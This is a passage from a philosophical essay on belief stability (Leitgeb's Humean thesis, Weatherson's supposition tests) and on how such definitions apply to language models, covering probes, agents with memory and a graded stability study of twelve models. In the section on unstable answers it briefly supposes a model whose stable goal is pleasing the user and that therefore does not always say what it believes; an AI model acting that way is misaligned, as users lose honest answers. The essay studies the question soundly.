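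Leitgeb could answer that when all the evidence is statistical, the context calls for the most cautious choice, so people should believe only what they are certain of. Staffel objects that stability would then explain nothing, because if attention and interests can prevent belief in every lottery, they would do so whether or not the propositions were stable. Leitgeb might say that stability still determines the candidates for belief and context determines the choice among them. But the coin toss removes p from the candidates even though it is still reasonable to believe p. The objection is strong if the theory is about belief in the ordinary sense. Leitgeb could say that it isn't, but Staffel points out that this would conflict with his aims.

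### The charge of scepticism

A natural worry about Leitgeb's theory is that it may allow people to believe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kelly and Lin's example of a doctor whose patient is gravely ill. She has a credence of 1/2 that he will live exactly one month, 1/4 that he will live two, 1/8 that he will live three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% confident that he will die within a year. But each month is as probable as all the later months put together, so only propositions she is certain of are P-stable. On Leitgeb's theory, she therefore cannot believe that he will die within a year, or even within fifty years.

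If the doctor shifts a tiny amount of probability from the third month to the first, the second month becomes more probable than all the later ones together. She may then believe that the patient will be dead within two months. It is strange that such a small change in her credences makes so much difference to what she may believe. Leitgeb could again say that she should just ask whether the patient will survive the year. With only two possibilities to consider, she may believe that he won't.

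Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life, and he supports this with calculations for three and four possibilities. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, extend these to 1,000 possibilities. They had a computer generate up to ten million random assignments of credences to the possibilities. For each one, they checked whether a person with those credences could believe anything that she wasn't certain of. These are the proportions of assignments for which the Humean thesis allowed it:

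| r | 3 possibilities | 10 possibilities | 1,000 possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 85% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 13% | 12% |

With a threshold of 0.9 and fifty or more possibilities, the ordinary threshold view and Lin and Kelly's rule both allowed an uncertain belief practically every time. The Humean thesis is much stricter because the possibilities a person rules out must together be far less probable than any single one she keeps. When r is 0.9, their combined probability must be less than a ninth of that one's. Douven and Rott also found that when the thesis did allow an uncertain belief, it was nearly always because the person could rule out the single least probable possibility, which is an uninformative belief when there are a thousand possibilities.

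Leitgeb's best reply is to keep r at 1/2. He notes that with three possibilities, almost every assignment of credences then allows some uncertain belief, and Douven and Rott agree that this holds for any number of possibilities. The reason is that two possibilities almost never have exactly the same probability, so a person can nearly always rule out the least probable one, but such a belief is often trivial.

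Another fair objection is that real credences aren't random. Someone who can see the lights on in a shop window gives most of her credence to a few possibilities and very little to the rest, which makes stable propositions much more common. Douven and Rott's percentages therefore don't measure what proportion of people's ordinary beliefs would survive. They show how lopsided a person's credences have to be before she can believe anything interesting under the theory. When there are many possibilities to consider, ordinary evidence often won't make her credences lopsided enough.

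Perhaps stability is a better condition for knowledge than for belief, as Eric Raidl and Niels Skovgaard-Olsen argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that any rational belief might turn out to be knowledge, so it should be stable. That reply should appeal to Weatherson, who also ties belief closely to knowledge. *Pluralism about Belief States*, a 2015 response to Leitgeb, questions whether a single state has to play every role he gives belief. It argues that if there are all-or-nothing states as well as credences, there may be many kinds of them, each playing some of these roles. Nadia might then have one state that lets her plan her morning and another that would stay stable under any supposition about the library.

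### What stays fixed for Leitgeb and for Weatherson

For Nadia's belief that the shop is open, the three conditions are:

| | What she supposes | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Weatherson in 2005 | That the shop is open, alone or together with other propositions she takes seriously | Her preferences among the options she is considering |
| Weatherson in 2024 | That the shop is open | Her answers to the questions she is interested in, and her reasons for them |
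| Leitgeb | Anything she doesn't disbelieve, among the possibilities she distinguishes | That her credence in the shop's being open is above r |

On Leitgeb's definition, it would be pointless to have her suppose that the shop is open, because the probability that it is open would then be 1 whatever she thought before. Weatherson's definition doesn't require checking how probable it is that the shop is open under other suppositions, unless she is interested in that question.

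Leitgeb's condition applies to the Zen monk even though he has no preferences, because it uses only credences. If the monk has a credence of 0.9 that the mountain is Everest and distinguishes only between Everest and K2, the condition allows him to believe that it is Everest but not that it is K2. Practical interests still help to determine which possibilities a person distinguishes and how cautious she should be. If a wasted trip would make Nadia miss her train, Leitgeb can say that she should make the more cautious choice and believe only what she is certain of. But his condition doesn't require this, since her credence of 0.95 is just as stable as before.

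The two theories also disagree about which questions can make someone lose a belief. On Weatherson's 2024 view, Nadia lost her belief that the shop was open when her friend asked her exactly how likely that was. On Leitgeb's view, she can keep it as long as she still distinguishes only two possibilities, that the shop is open and that it is closed. If her friend instead asks how five coins landed, she keeps her belief on Weatherson's view, because she would give the same answer whether or not she supposed that the shop was open. On Leitgeb's view, she loses it if she combines the possible results of the tosses with the possibilities about the shop.

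## What the definitions require of a language model

To find out whether Nadia believes that the shop is open, we can ask her what she would do if it were. It is obvious who has to answer and what it means for her to suppose something, but neither is obvious for a language model, an AI system that developers train to continue text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People disagree about whether these systems have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this dispute to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Before we can apply the definitions to a language model, we have to decide what in the system is supposed to have the beliefs, what counts as its answer, what counts as its supposing something, and which questions it is interested in.

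### How a language model produces an answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a user who types "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" in front of it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers for the final token to give every possible next token a probability, which should be high for "Louisiana" and very low for "aardvark". The system picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

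The model's calculations depend on a huge set of numbers called weights, which training sets. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, people or other AI models rate the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The weights then normally stay the same while people use the model. The numbers the model calculates from a particular text, called activations, are different for every text.

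Nobody designed a part of the network to hold beliefs. A belief about the date of the Battle of Agincourt could be a property of the weights, of the activations that a question produces, or of how the whole system tends to respond.

### What the believer is

The belief might belong to the trained network, but the same network can continue both a school essay that dates Agincourt to 1415 and a novel that moves it to 1515. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pre-training teaches a model many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". On that account, it may be the Assistant that believes the battle was in 1415.

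Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, chooses something narrower. He argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. A third candidate is an agent, a language model inside a larger program that lets it keep notes, make plans and carry them out.

On Weatherson's 2024 definition, it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to each conversation, or each agent, than to the network. What someone believes depends on the questions they are currently interested in, and one network can take part in thousands of conversations at once. Suppose one user asks it about Chamari's bet, which risks the future of humanity on the date of Agincourt. If the network were the believer, that question would remove its belief about the date, even in a conversation where another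 user was only counting centuries.

The network still matters because all these conversations share its weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare the weights to the beliefs people have when they aren't thinking about them, and the activations to the beliefs they have in mind. They use this comparison to answer an argument based on Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the activations respond to evidence. A model often does better on a task after seeing a few examples in the conversation, even if it retains nothing afterwards.

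### What counts as an answer

The simplest option is to treat the text the system produces as its answer. The system picks tokens partly at random, so it may answer "six" one time and "five" another. Researchers would therefore have to ask the same question many times and see which answer is most common.

They could also look at the probabilities from which the system picks its words. Leitgeb's condition needs something like this, but the probability of a word is not yet a credence. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.9 to answers that date the battle to 1415, and 0.1 to all other answers. If we treat each date as one possibility, the proposition that the battle was in 1415 is stable. But the model can give the same date in different words, such as "1415", "in 1415" and "October 1415". If we treat each wording as a possibility, and the 0.9 divides equally among twenty of them,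 each has a probability of 0.045. That is less than the 0.1 for the other answers, so the proposition is no longer stable. Nadia's belief about her umbrella had the same problem when she remembered that the library had two floors. The problem is easier to solve here, because we can group answers that mean the same thing.

Even then, the total might reflect something other than confidence, since fine-tuning rewards answers that people like. A model may also write that it is 80% sure while giving its answer a probability of 0.97. Leitgeb's theory doesn't specify which of these numbers is the model's credence.

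The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe for truth might similarly show whether a model represents a sentence as true. But it might instead detect whether most Westerners would accept the sentence, or whether the sentence is easy to check online, because true sentences in the probe's training examples tend to have these properties too.

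Weatherson's 2005 definition requires preferences, which are harder to find. Ramsey's method would be to offer the model bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the winnings and might not care about money even if it could. If it writes "I would take the bet", it may only be predicting what a person would write. Researchers could observe how an AI agent pursues its task, but would then have to decide whether the task gives it preferences.

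### What counts as supposing

To make a model suppose that the battle was in 1515, a researcher could type "Suppose the battle was in 1515", state it as a fact, or alter the model's activations so that it calculates as though this were true.

Stating the supposition as a fact is the least suitable method. The model might defer to the user, correct the user, or treat the sentence as the beginning of a story. A changed answer may show only that the model tends to agree with users. Being told something also differs from supposing it, as in the example of Nadia, whose friends might have been planning a surprise party.

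Asking the model to suppose that p is true comes closer to Weatherson's 2024 comparison of a question Q with the conditional question "If p, Q?" It is less suitable for definitions that use conditional credences, because the probability of a word after the sentence "Suppose the battle was in 1515" is different from the probability of a claim given that the battle was in 1515, even though a model's probabilities are always conditional on the text so far. That sentence is more common in puzzles and historical fiction than in textbooks, which may affect the probabilities of the words that follow it.

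For those definitions, researchers can calculate the conditional credence from separate answers. If a model gives a probability of 0.95 that the shop is open and 0.76 that it is open and has bread, its credence that the shop has bread, given that it is open, should be 0.80. If it answers 0.6 when asked to suppose that the shop is open, either its credences are incoherent or it isn't supposing in the sense these definitions require.

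Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the third method with a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. They imagine finding its activation for the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushing it towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the information about umbrellas. Altering the activation is more like changing a belief than supposing something. When Erwin, who has read about Agincourt, supposes that it was in 1515, he doesn't forget that it was in 1415, but the altered model might have no record of the original information. The alteration could also disturb other things in the model. But the method can help to show why a model gives an answer, which Weatherson's definition also requires us to know.

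### Which questions the system is interested in

On the 2024 definition, a person who believes p gives the same answer to every question she is currently interested in, whether or not she supposes p. A system that is interested in nothing passes this test trivially, because there are no questions for the test to cover. It passes both for the proposition that the Battle of Agincourt was fought in 1415 and for the proposition that it was fought in 1515.

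Weatherson's other condition, that the believer would take p as given in some possible decision, doesn't necessarily help. A network might take 1415 as given when advising a museum and 1515 as given when planning the plot of the novel. If it has no interests of its own while nobody is using it, it meets both conditions for both dates during that time. The 2005 definition had the same trouble with the Zen monk. Weatherson's solution, a preference for believing what is more likely than not, helps here only if we can explain why an idle network would have even that preference.

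We could instead say that a model is interested in every question someone might ask it, but then it would fail to meet the definitions for nearly every proposition, just as trivially. Someone might ask whether to accept Chamari's bet, or exactly how probable it is that the battle was in 1415. Unless the model is certain of the date, supposing that the battle was in 1415 should change its answers to both questions.

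A more sensible proposal is that a system is interested in the questions it is working on. In a conversation, these include the user's question and any that the model raises to answer it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into smaller goals, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. If such an agent is trying to find out why a test failed, it is reasonable to say that it is currently interested in that question.

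The agent may count as interested in a question even if it works on the test only because a user told it to. People also become interested in questions because their employers ask them to, and Weatherson allows that a cat can wonder where a mouse is. If this still seems too generous, it would be better to say that the definition doesn't apply to the system than that the system believes everything. Weatherson can say this because he also requires a believer to be the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

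A useful test of a model's belief about the date of Agincourt needs a question whose answer depends on that date. If the question is about Jupiter's moons, the model can suppose either of two dates for the battle without changing its answer.

### Counting the centuries since Agincourt

Erwin's question was how many full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt. The answer is six if the battle was in October 1415 and five if it was in October 1515. (The model doesn't need to know today's exact date, because both answers are right from late 2015 to late 2115.) We can ask a model the plain question and then ask it again under each supposition, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence. Four possible systems would give these answers:

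| How the system works | Plain question | If it was in 1415 | If it was in 1515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works out the answer from the date 1415 | Six | Six | Five |
| It works out the answer from the date 1515 | Five | Six | Five |
| It repeats "six" whenever a question mentions Agincourt and centuries | Six | Six | Six |
| It repeats "six" for the plain question but does the subtraction if the question includes a date | Six | Six | Five |

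If we look only at whether the answers match, the system that works from 1415 gives the same answer when it supposes that date and a different one when it supposes 1515. This suggests that it believes the battle was in 1415. The system that works from 1515 shows the opposite pattern. The system that always repeats "six" gives the same answer for both dates, so including a false date shows whether a model's answer is stable only because the model ignores the supposition.

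Real models have made errors of this kind. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the boy's surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died, or to emphasise that the surgeon was a man. Their answers were stable, but that hardly suggests they believed the new details.

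The system that repeats "six" only for the plain question is harder to detect, because it gives the same answers as the system that works from 1415. It might have learned "six" from articles about the battle's 600th anniversary without connecting that answer to the date. When it supposes that the battle was in 1415, it gets "six" by subtraction. On Weatherson's 2024 definition, it doesn't believe that the battle was in 1415 while it is answering this question, because it gives the two answers for different reasons.

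It would help to ask more questions, such as whether Columbus had already reached America at the time of the battle. The answer is no if the battle was in 1415 and yes if it was in 1515. A model that had only memorised "six" might get this wrong. But it might also have memorised the answer to the Columbus question, and if we keep adding memorised answers, we end up with something like Block's lookup-table machine.

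A more direct test would be to change the date stored in the network. If its plain answer then changes from six to five, that answer depended on the date. If the change succeeds and the answer is still six, the answer came from somewhere else. We would first have to find the date, though, and be sure that we hadn't changed anything else.

Researchers can in principle discover this kind of difference. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. With much more training, it learned a general method that also worked on new examples, and it stopped relying on memorisation. It answered the training examples correctly at both stages, but by different methods.

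One could also read the reasons a model writes down. It might write that the battle was in 1415, subtract, and answer "six". This would be evidence that it took the date as given, just as Sully took it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004. However, Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it is easy to produce a justification for a model's decision that has little to do with how the model made it.

Reasons also include what justifies an answer, and to assess that, we would have to ask whether the model's training data provided good evidence for the date. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable, but decided this was too hard to test. So experiments can show something about what causes a model's answers, but they are less likely to show that the model has the same justification for both answers.

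### Shanahan's caution

Many philosophers and computer scientists had taken positions on whether language models have beliefs without using any of these tests. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan warned that conversation with these systems can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although they are fundamentally unlike us. People often took him to mean that a language model could never be more than a predictor of words, an interpretation Shanahan (2024) rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He says that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, and that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. A chatbot does behave, but he thinks we still need caveats when we say that it believes something, though they become less necessary as systems become more sophisticated.

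Weatherson's definitions support much of this. An idle network has no options to choose between and no questions to answer, so it can at best satisfy them trivially. But the definitions don't support a stronger argument that Herrmann and Levinstein find in Shanahan's earlier work, that a bare model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system gets the reward. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and people became good at finding out what is true as a result. Similarly, a model that stored the date of Agincourt could use it to predict many different sentences.

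Grzankowski and colleagues criticise a broader group of arguments that a model has no mental states because of its history or mechanism. One argument is that we don't need beliefs to explain a model's answers because matrix multiplication already explains them. But we can also explain what a person does by describing her neurons, and few people conclude that she has no beliefs. The mechanical explanation also predicts very little. Every system in the table could be a next-token predictor, but only some would give the right answer about Columbus. If we know that a model uses the date 1415, we can predict its answers to many questions we haven't yet asked.

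They also discuss an argument by Emily Bender and colleagues that a language model can't understand text because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict their words or earn their approval, and that it is hard to prove that it hasn't. Weatherson's conditions don't include how a system acquired its beliefs, although an account of what it takes to have a reason might.

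### Judging by behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it gives a good explanation of its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, because of evidence that they can use names to refer to new things. The paper doesn't claim to prove that the view is right. On this view, the relevant behaviour includes what a system would do as well as what it does, so a model's answers under suppositions are relevant too.

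Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion from his dispositional account. His post *Superficialism about Belief* (2020) includes emotional responses and inner speech among the relevant dispositions. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he applies the account to language models and robots. Because they may lack conscious experience, which he counts as part of ordinary belief, he introduces the term "belief\*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. He expects it to be practical to describe some AI systems as having belief\*, and thinks people might forgivably just say "belief".

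Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has one. The term lets people discuss what a model will do without first agreeing about its mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief.

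Matching answers under supposition are good evidence that a model has a quasi-belief, but they aren't enough for belief on the 2024 definition. Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs about anything its programmers had covered, and so would a model that had memorised "six" along with enough other answers. Schwitzgebel could say that the two systems with identical answers in the table will behave differently somewhere, and that we should keep testing them. This is usually sensible advice for real systems. But if their behaviour never differed, Schwitzgebel would have little reason to distinguish them, while Weatherson would still want to know how each produced its answers.

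### Unstable answers

A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because it makes their behaviour hard to explain as the pursuit of a goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a different agent, for example one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a poem. The second is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

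Weatherson's definition fits well with the idea of separate agents, since it allows beliefs to change from one conversation to another, but only when the questions of interest change. If "When was Agincourt?" and "What year was Agincourt?" get different answers, no difference in interests explains why. We could still say that each wording creates a new believer, but then attributing beliefs would hardly help us predict anything. The other reply makes a model's text a poor guide to its beliefs, so we would need to find out what is happening inside the model.

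Sensitivity to wording also complicates the Agincourt test, because we can't add a supposition without adding words. Researchers could control for this by also testing an irrelevant supposition, such as "If Paris is in France". If it changes the answer as often as "If the battle was in 1415" does, the changes are evidence of the model's sensitivity to wording, not of whether it believes the date.

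Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from isolated failures. They compare a model with a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. We would doubt that the student understood arithmetic, but a model's failure may have another explanation. Models have had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", perhaps because they receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", which would make the error more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the question should have named Noah.

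This defence is reasonable when a model fails occasionally, and Weatherson also allows for occasional slips. It is less helpful when the failures are systematic. A student might understand arithmetic and be unable to show it, but on Weatherson's definition, someone who is disposed to answer differently when supposing p does not believe p. We would still have to check that the supposition caused the different answer. A model that answers "four" on the supposition that the battle was in 1515 may have subtracted wrongly.

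### Agents with memory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think the best candidates for belief are language agents, which use a language model to plan and act but keep their memories in a separate file. Their main example is the agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each agent's observations as sentences in its memory. The language model rates how important the memories are, picks out relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions in its plans.

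Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence expressing it. They argue that this satisfies most theories of belief. Interpretationists can explain the agent's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. For representationalists, the sentences have meanings and affect what the agent does, so it literally thinks in English. On Schwitzgebel's view, the agent would be at least a borderline believer even if it isn't conscious. Psychofunctionalists might disagree that the agent has beliefs, because they define belief by its role in human psychology.

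Weatherson's definition supports them only in part. Suppose an agent's memory contains the sentence "The café is closed on Friday", but the program doesn't retrieve it, and the agent plans a party at the café on Friday. If we ask the agent to suppose that the café is closed that day, it will choose somewhere else. By this test, while the agent is planning, it doesn't believe that the café is closed, although the sentence is in its memory. The agent is like Schwitzgebel's driver, who forgot the email about the bridge until he got there.

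Agents do have a practical advantage for researchers. Their plans show which questions they are working on, and a sentence in an agent's memory is much easier to delete or replace than a fact in a network. If changing "Friday" to "Saturday" in the sentence about the café changes the plan accordingly, that is good evidence that the sentence was one of the reasons for the plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about agents. They note that agents get their goals from users, that current agents typically start each session with no memories, and that training and instructions may leave them with a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The lack of lasting memory isn't a serious problem for Weatherson, since on his view a belief can last for only as long as someone is considering a question. The patchwork matters more, especially for the 2005 definition,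 because a supposition can't leave an agent's preferences unchanged if the agent has no settled preferences.

### Looking inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein think that researchers should look for beliefs in a model's activations, because they have much better access to these than to anything in a human brain. They propose four standards that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

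- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It treats rewordings of a sentence alike, gives opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and also works for combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its output, in the way that something with beliefs would rely on them.

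All four requirements are necessary because many things besides belief can meet some of them. A representation of what most Westerners think could be both accurate and coherent. Earlier probes that seemed to detect truth failed when researchers added the word "not" to statements. Uniformity is required partly because researchers can't read a model's beliefs on new subjects if the model represents each subject differently.

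Of these standards, Weatherson's 2024 definition most clearly supports use. The two systems with identical answers differ in whether they use the date for the plain question, and his requirement about reasons is meant to detect that difference. His definition doesn't require uniformity. It doesn't require accuracy either, since a system that consistently worked from 1515 could believe that date. Herrmann and Levinstein could agree that a system can believe this one wrong date, because they require accuracy only over a suitable range of subjects. Their coherence standard has more in common with Leitgeb's theory, which requires credences to obey the laws of probability. They also mention Leitgeb when they suggest that some of a model's beliefs should perhaps survive new information during a conversation, but they leave this open.

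*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if a language model's internal states represent the world, they may not meet the minimum requirements for belief, which include having truth as their standard of correctness. It therefore rejects as too quick the argument that language models must have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. Ross and Schroeder made a similar objection to Weatherson's 2005 definition. The later definition partly answers the objection, because under it a model that takes a false date as given has made a mistake in its reasoning even if it answers the user's question correctly.

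Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Grzankowski and colleagues think we can attribute beliefs to language models in a limited sense. They use Jerry Fodor's account, on which a belief is an internal state that has a meaning and plays roughly the role that common sense gives to belief. They call such a state an "F-belief". Human belief may involve much more, such as emotion or self-awareness, but they argue that if a model has F-beliefs, it has something genuinely mental, not just something that fits an arbitrary definition.

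We could likewise treat Weatherson's conditions as describing a simple kind of belief that a machine might have without everything that goes with belief in people. A model that uses the date 1415 to count the centuries since Agincourt could then have this kind of belief about the battle while it counts, unlike a model that has only memorised the answer "six". This assumes we are willing to say that the first model is interested in the question and has reasons for its answers.

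## Measuring whether a model's judgments survive supposition

Leitgeb's condition uses only probabilities, so it is easier to test on a language model than Weatherson's definitions. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn it into a score in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They want the score to reflect how fragile a model's judgment is. If a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, they consider its judgment about Oslo more fragile than its judgment about Paris.

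### Graded belief stability

They start from the Humean thesis, which *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) calls the more permissive version of Leitgeb's theory. Even on this version, one supposition that lowers a proposition's probability too far is enough to disqualify it. Dies and colleagues instead count how many suppositions it survives. If P is something the model believes, and t is the model's threshold for belief, the graded belief stability of P is

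γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x can be any statement on a fixed list, other than P, that the model doesn't disbelieve. If there are 1,000 such statements and P stays above the threshold for 880 of them, its stability is 0.88. Leitgeb's condition would simply reject P.

The list contains only separate statements, but Leitgeb's condition also covers combinations of them. Supposing that her umbrella was either in the library or on the bus most threatened Nadia's belief that it wasn't on the bus, and a list of separate places would leave out that supposition. So a belief could have a stability of 1 and still fail Leitgeb's condition.

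The Oslo example also fits Leitgeb's theory less well than it seems to. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that his theory allows only suppositions compatible with everything the person believes. Someone who believes that Oslo is in Norway, and that it is in only one country, must disbelieve that it is in Sweden, so supposing that it is in Sweden can't count against her belief. A model that believes Oslo is in Norway but leaves open whether it is in Sweden breaks Leitgeb's rules, so low stability in a case like this is a sign of incoherence.

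### From activations to a score

Dies and colleagues tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. The models came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The three lists of statements are about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Each list has true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", false statements, and statements about invented things, labeled Neither, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A model has nothing to recall about Norminsk, so it should suspend judgment.

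For each model and list, the method works like this:

1. The researchers train a probe on the model's activations for some of the statements, using the correct labels. The probe then gives any new statement probabilities of being True, False and Neither, which add up to 1.
2. They apply the probe to statements it hasn't seen. If True gets the highest probability, they count the statement as one of the model's beliefs. If False does, they count it as a disbelief, and if Neither does, as suspended judgment.
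3. They set the threshold t at the lowest probability of True that any of these beliefs has.
4. For every belief P and every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, they give the model the sentence "Given x, P". Another probe estimates the probability that this sentence is true, and they use the result as Pr(P | x). They call this the Direct Conditional estimator.

A model has about 600 to 700 beliefs per list, and there are 1,000 to 1,600 statements that it doesn't disbelieve. The last step therefore takes about 700,000 to a million sentences for each model and list.

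To train the probe for these sentences, the researchers used a rule from the logicians Cooper and Cantwell to decide when "Given x, P" is true. If x is true or Neither, the sentence has the same value as P. If x is false, the sentence is Neither.

The "beliefs" in this study are the probe's classifications. The probe's training labels marked which statements are true, not which ones the model believes, so the probe may be detecting some other property that true statements tend to share, as Herrmann and Levinstein warned. Dies and colleagues therefore treat the probe's probabilities as estimates of how far the model supports a statement, not as direct measurements of the model's credences.

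### Results for twelve models

These are the medians for each domain:

| | City Locations | Medical Indications | Word Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in stability that probability alone predicts | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Correlation between two models in what probability doesn't predict | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Correction needed to make the probabilities coherent | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

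Judgments about cities were the most stable in 11 of the 12 models. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

Measuring stability is useful only if it adds information that probability doesn't already provide. To test this, Dies and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a belief's stability from its probability, then tried it on beliefs they hadn't used to fit it. The curve accounted for less than half of the variation in stability in each domain. Some of the remaining variation is systematic, because models tended to agree about which statements were more or less stable than their probability predicted. The correlation was positive for 99% of pairs of models, though usually weak. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement might come from the statements or the measuring method, since every model got the same statements and the same kind of probe.

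They also checked whether the probabilities for x, for P and for "Given x, P" could belong to one coherent set. For every model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs passed. Most of the errors were fairly small, with typical corrections of 1.5 percentage points for cities and about 5 or 6 for drugs and words. The small errors are reassuring about the probabilities, but less so about the stability scores, because a tiny correction can move a belief across the threshold. The check also took one pair at a time, so a model could pass it for every pair and still have probabilities that don't fit together as a whole.

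### A threshold below one half

Leitgeb's threshold is never below 1/2. With three classes, though, True can be the most probable class at just over 1/3, so t can be almost that low. The actual thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557 and were below 0.5 in 20 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, including all 12 for Word Definitions.

A low threshold is reasonable for deciding what a model believes. If a statement has a probability of 0.4 of being True, 0.3 of being False and 0.3 of being Neither, True is still the best classification. But when the model supposes x, the test checks only whether the probability of True is above t. If t is 0.36, P survives even when "Given x, P" has a probability of 0.37 of being True and 0.60 of being False. If supposing x makes P more likely false than true, the model does not seem to believe P on that supposition.

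The threshold t also depends on a single statement, so if the probe narrowly classifies one doubtful statement as True, t falls and every other belief in that domain more easily counts as stable. Dies and colleagues chose this method to avoid imposing an outside number, which would have invited Stalnaker's complaint about arbitrary thresholds. They describe t as a minimum that depends on the model, the domain and the probe, not as a standard of rationality.

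### Doubt about the supposition

When Nadia supposed that the shop was open, she divided her remaining probabilities by 0.95. The Direct Conditional estimator leaves out this division. For a coherent model, it gives the probability that P is true and x isn't false. With this estimator, Nadia's credence that she will get bread, given that the shop is open, would be 0.76 instead of 0.80. A coherent model's estimate for P can never exceed P's initial probability, so no supposition can support P.

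The difference is larger when x is more doubtful. Suppose P has a probability of 0.8 and x is an unrelated statement with a probability of 0.5. (If x were any less likely, the model would disbelieve it.) The ordinary conditional probability of P given x is still 0.8, but the Direct Conditional estimate for a coherent model is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, P fails to survive an irrelevant supposition.

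Dies and colleagues left out the division on purpose. Their threshold uses undivided probabilities, so they wanted the estimates on the same scale. They also wanted a shift from True to Neither to count against a belief. These reasons are sensible, but without the division the estimator still depends on the chance that x is false, so it doesn't test supposition in the usual sense.

This may not be the main cause of the low scores, because statements that a model doesn't disbelieve often have only a small probability of being false. A bigger problem may be that the probe for "Given x, P" gives too much probability to Neither. In 68% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and domain, it gave Neither more probability than a coherent model could. The researchers suggest that x, which comes first in the sentence, may affect how the model represents the rest.

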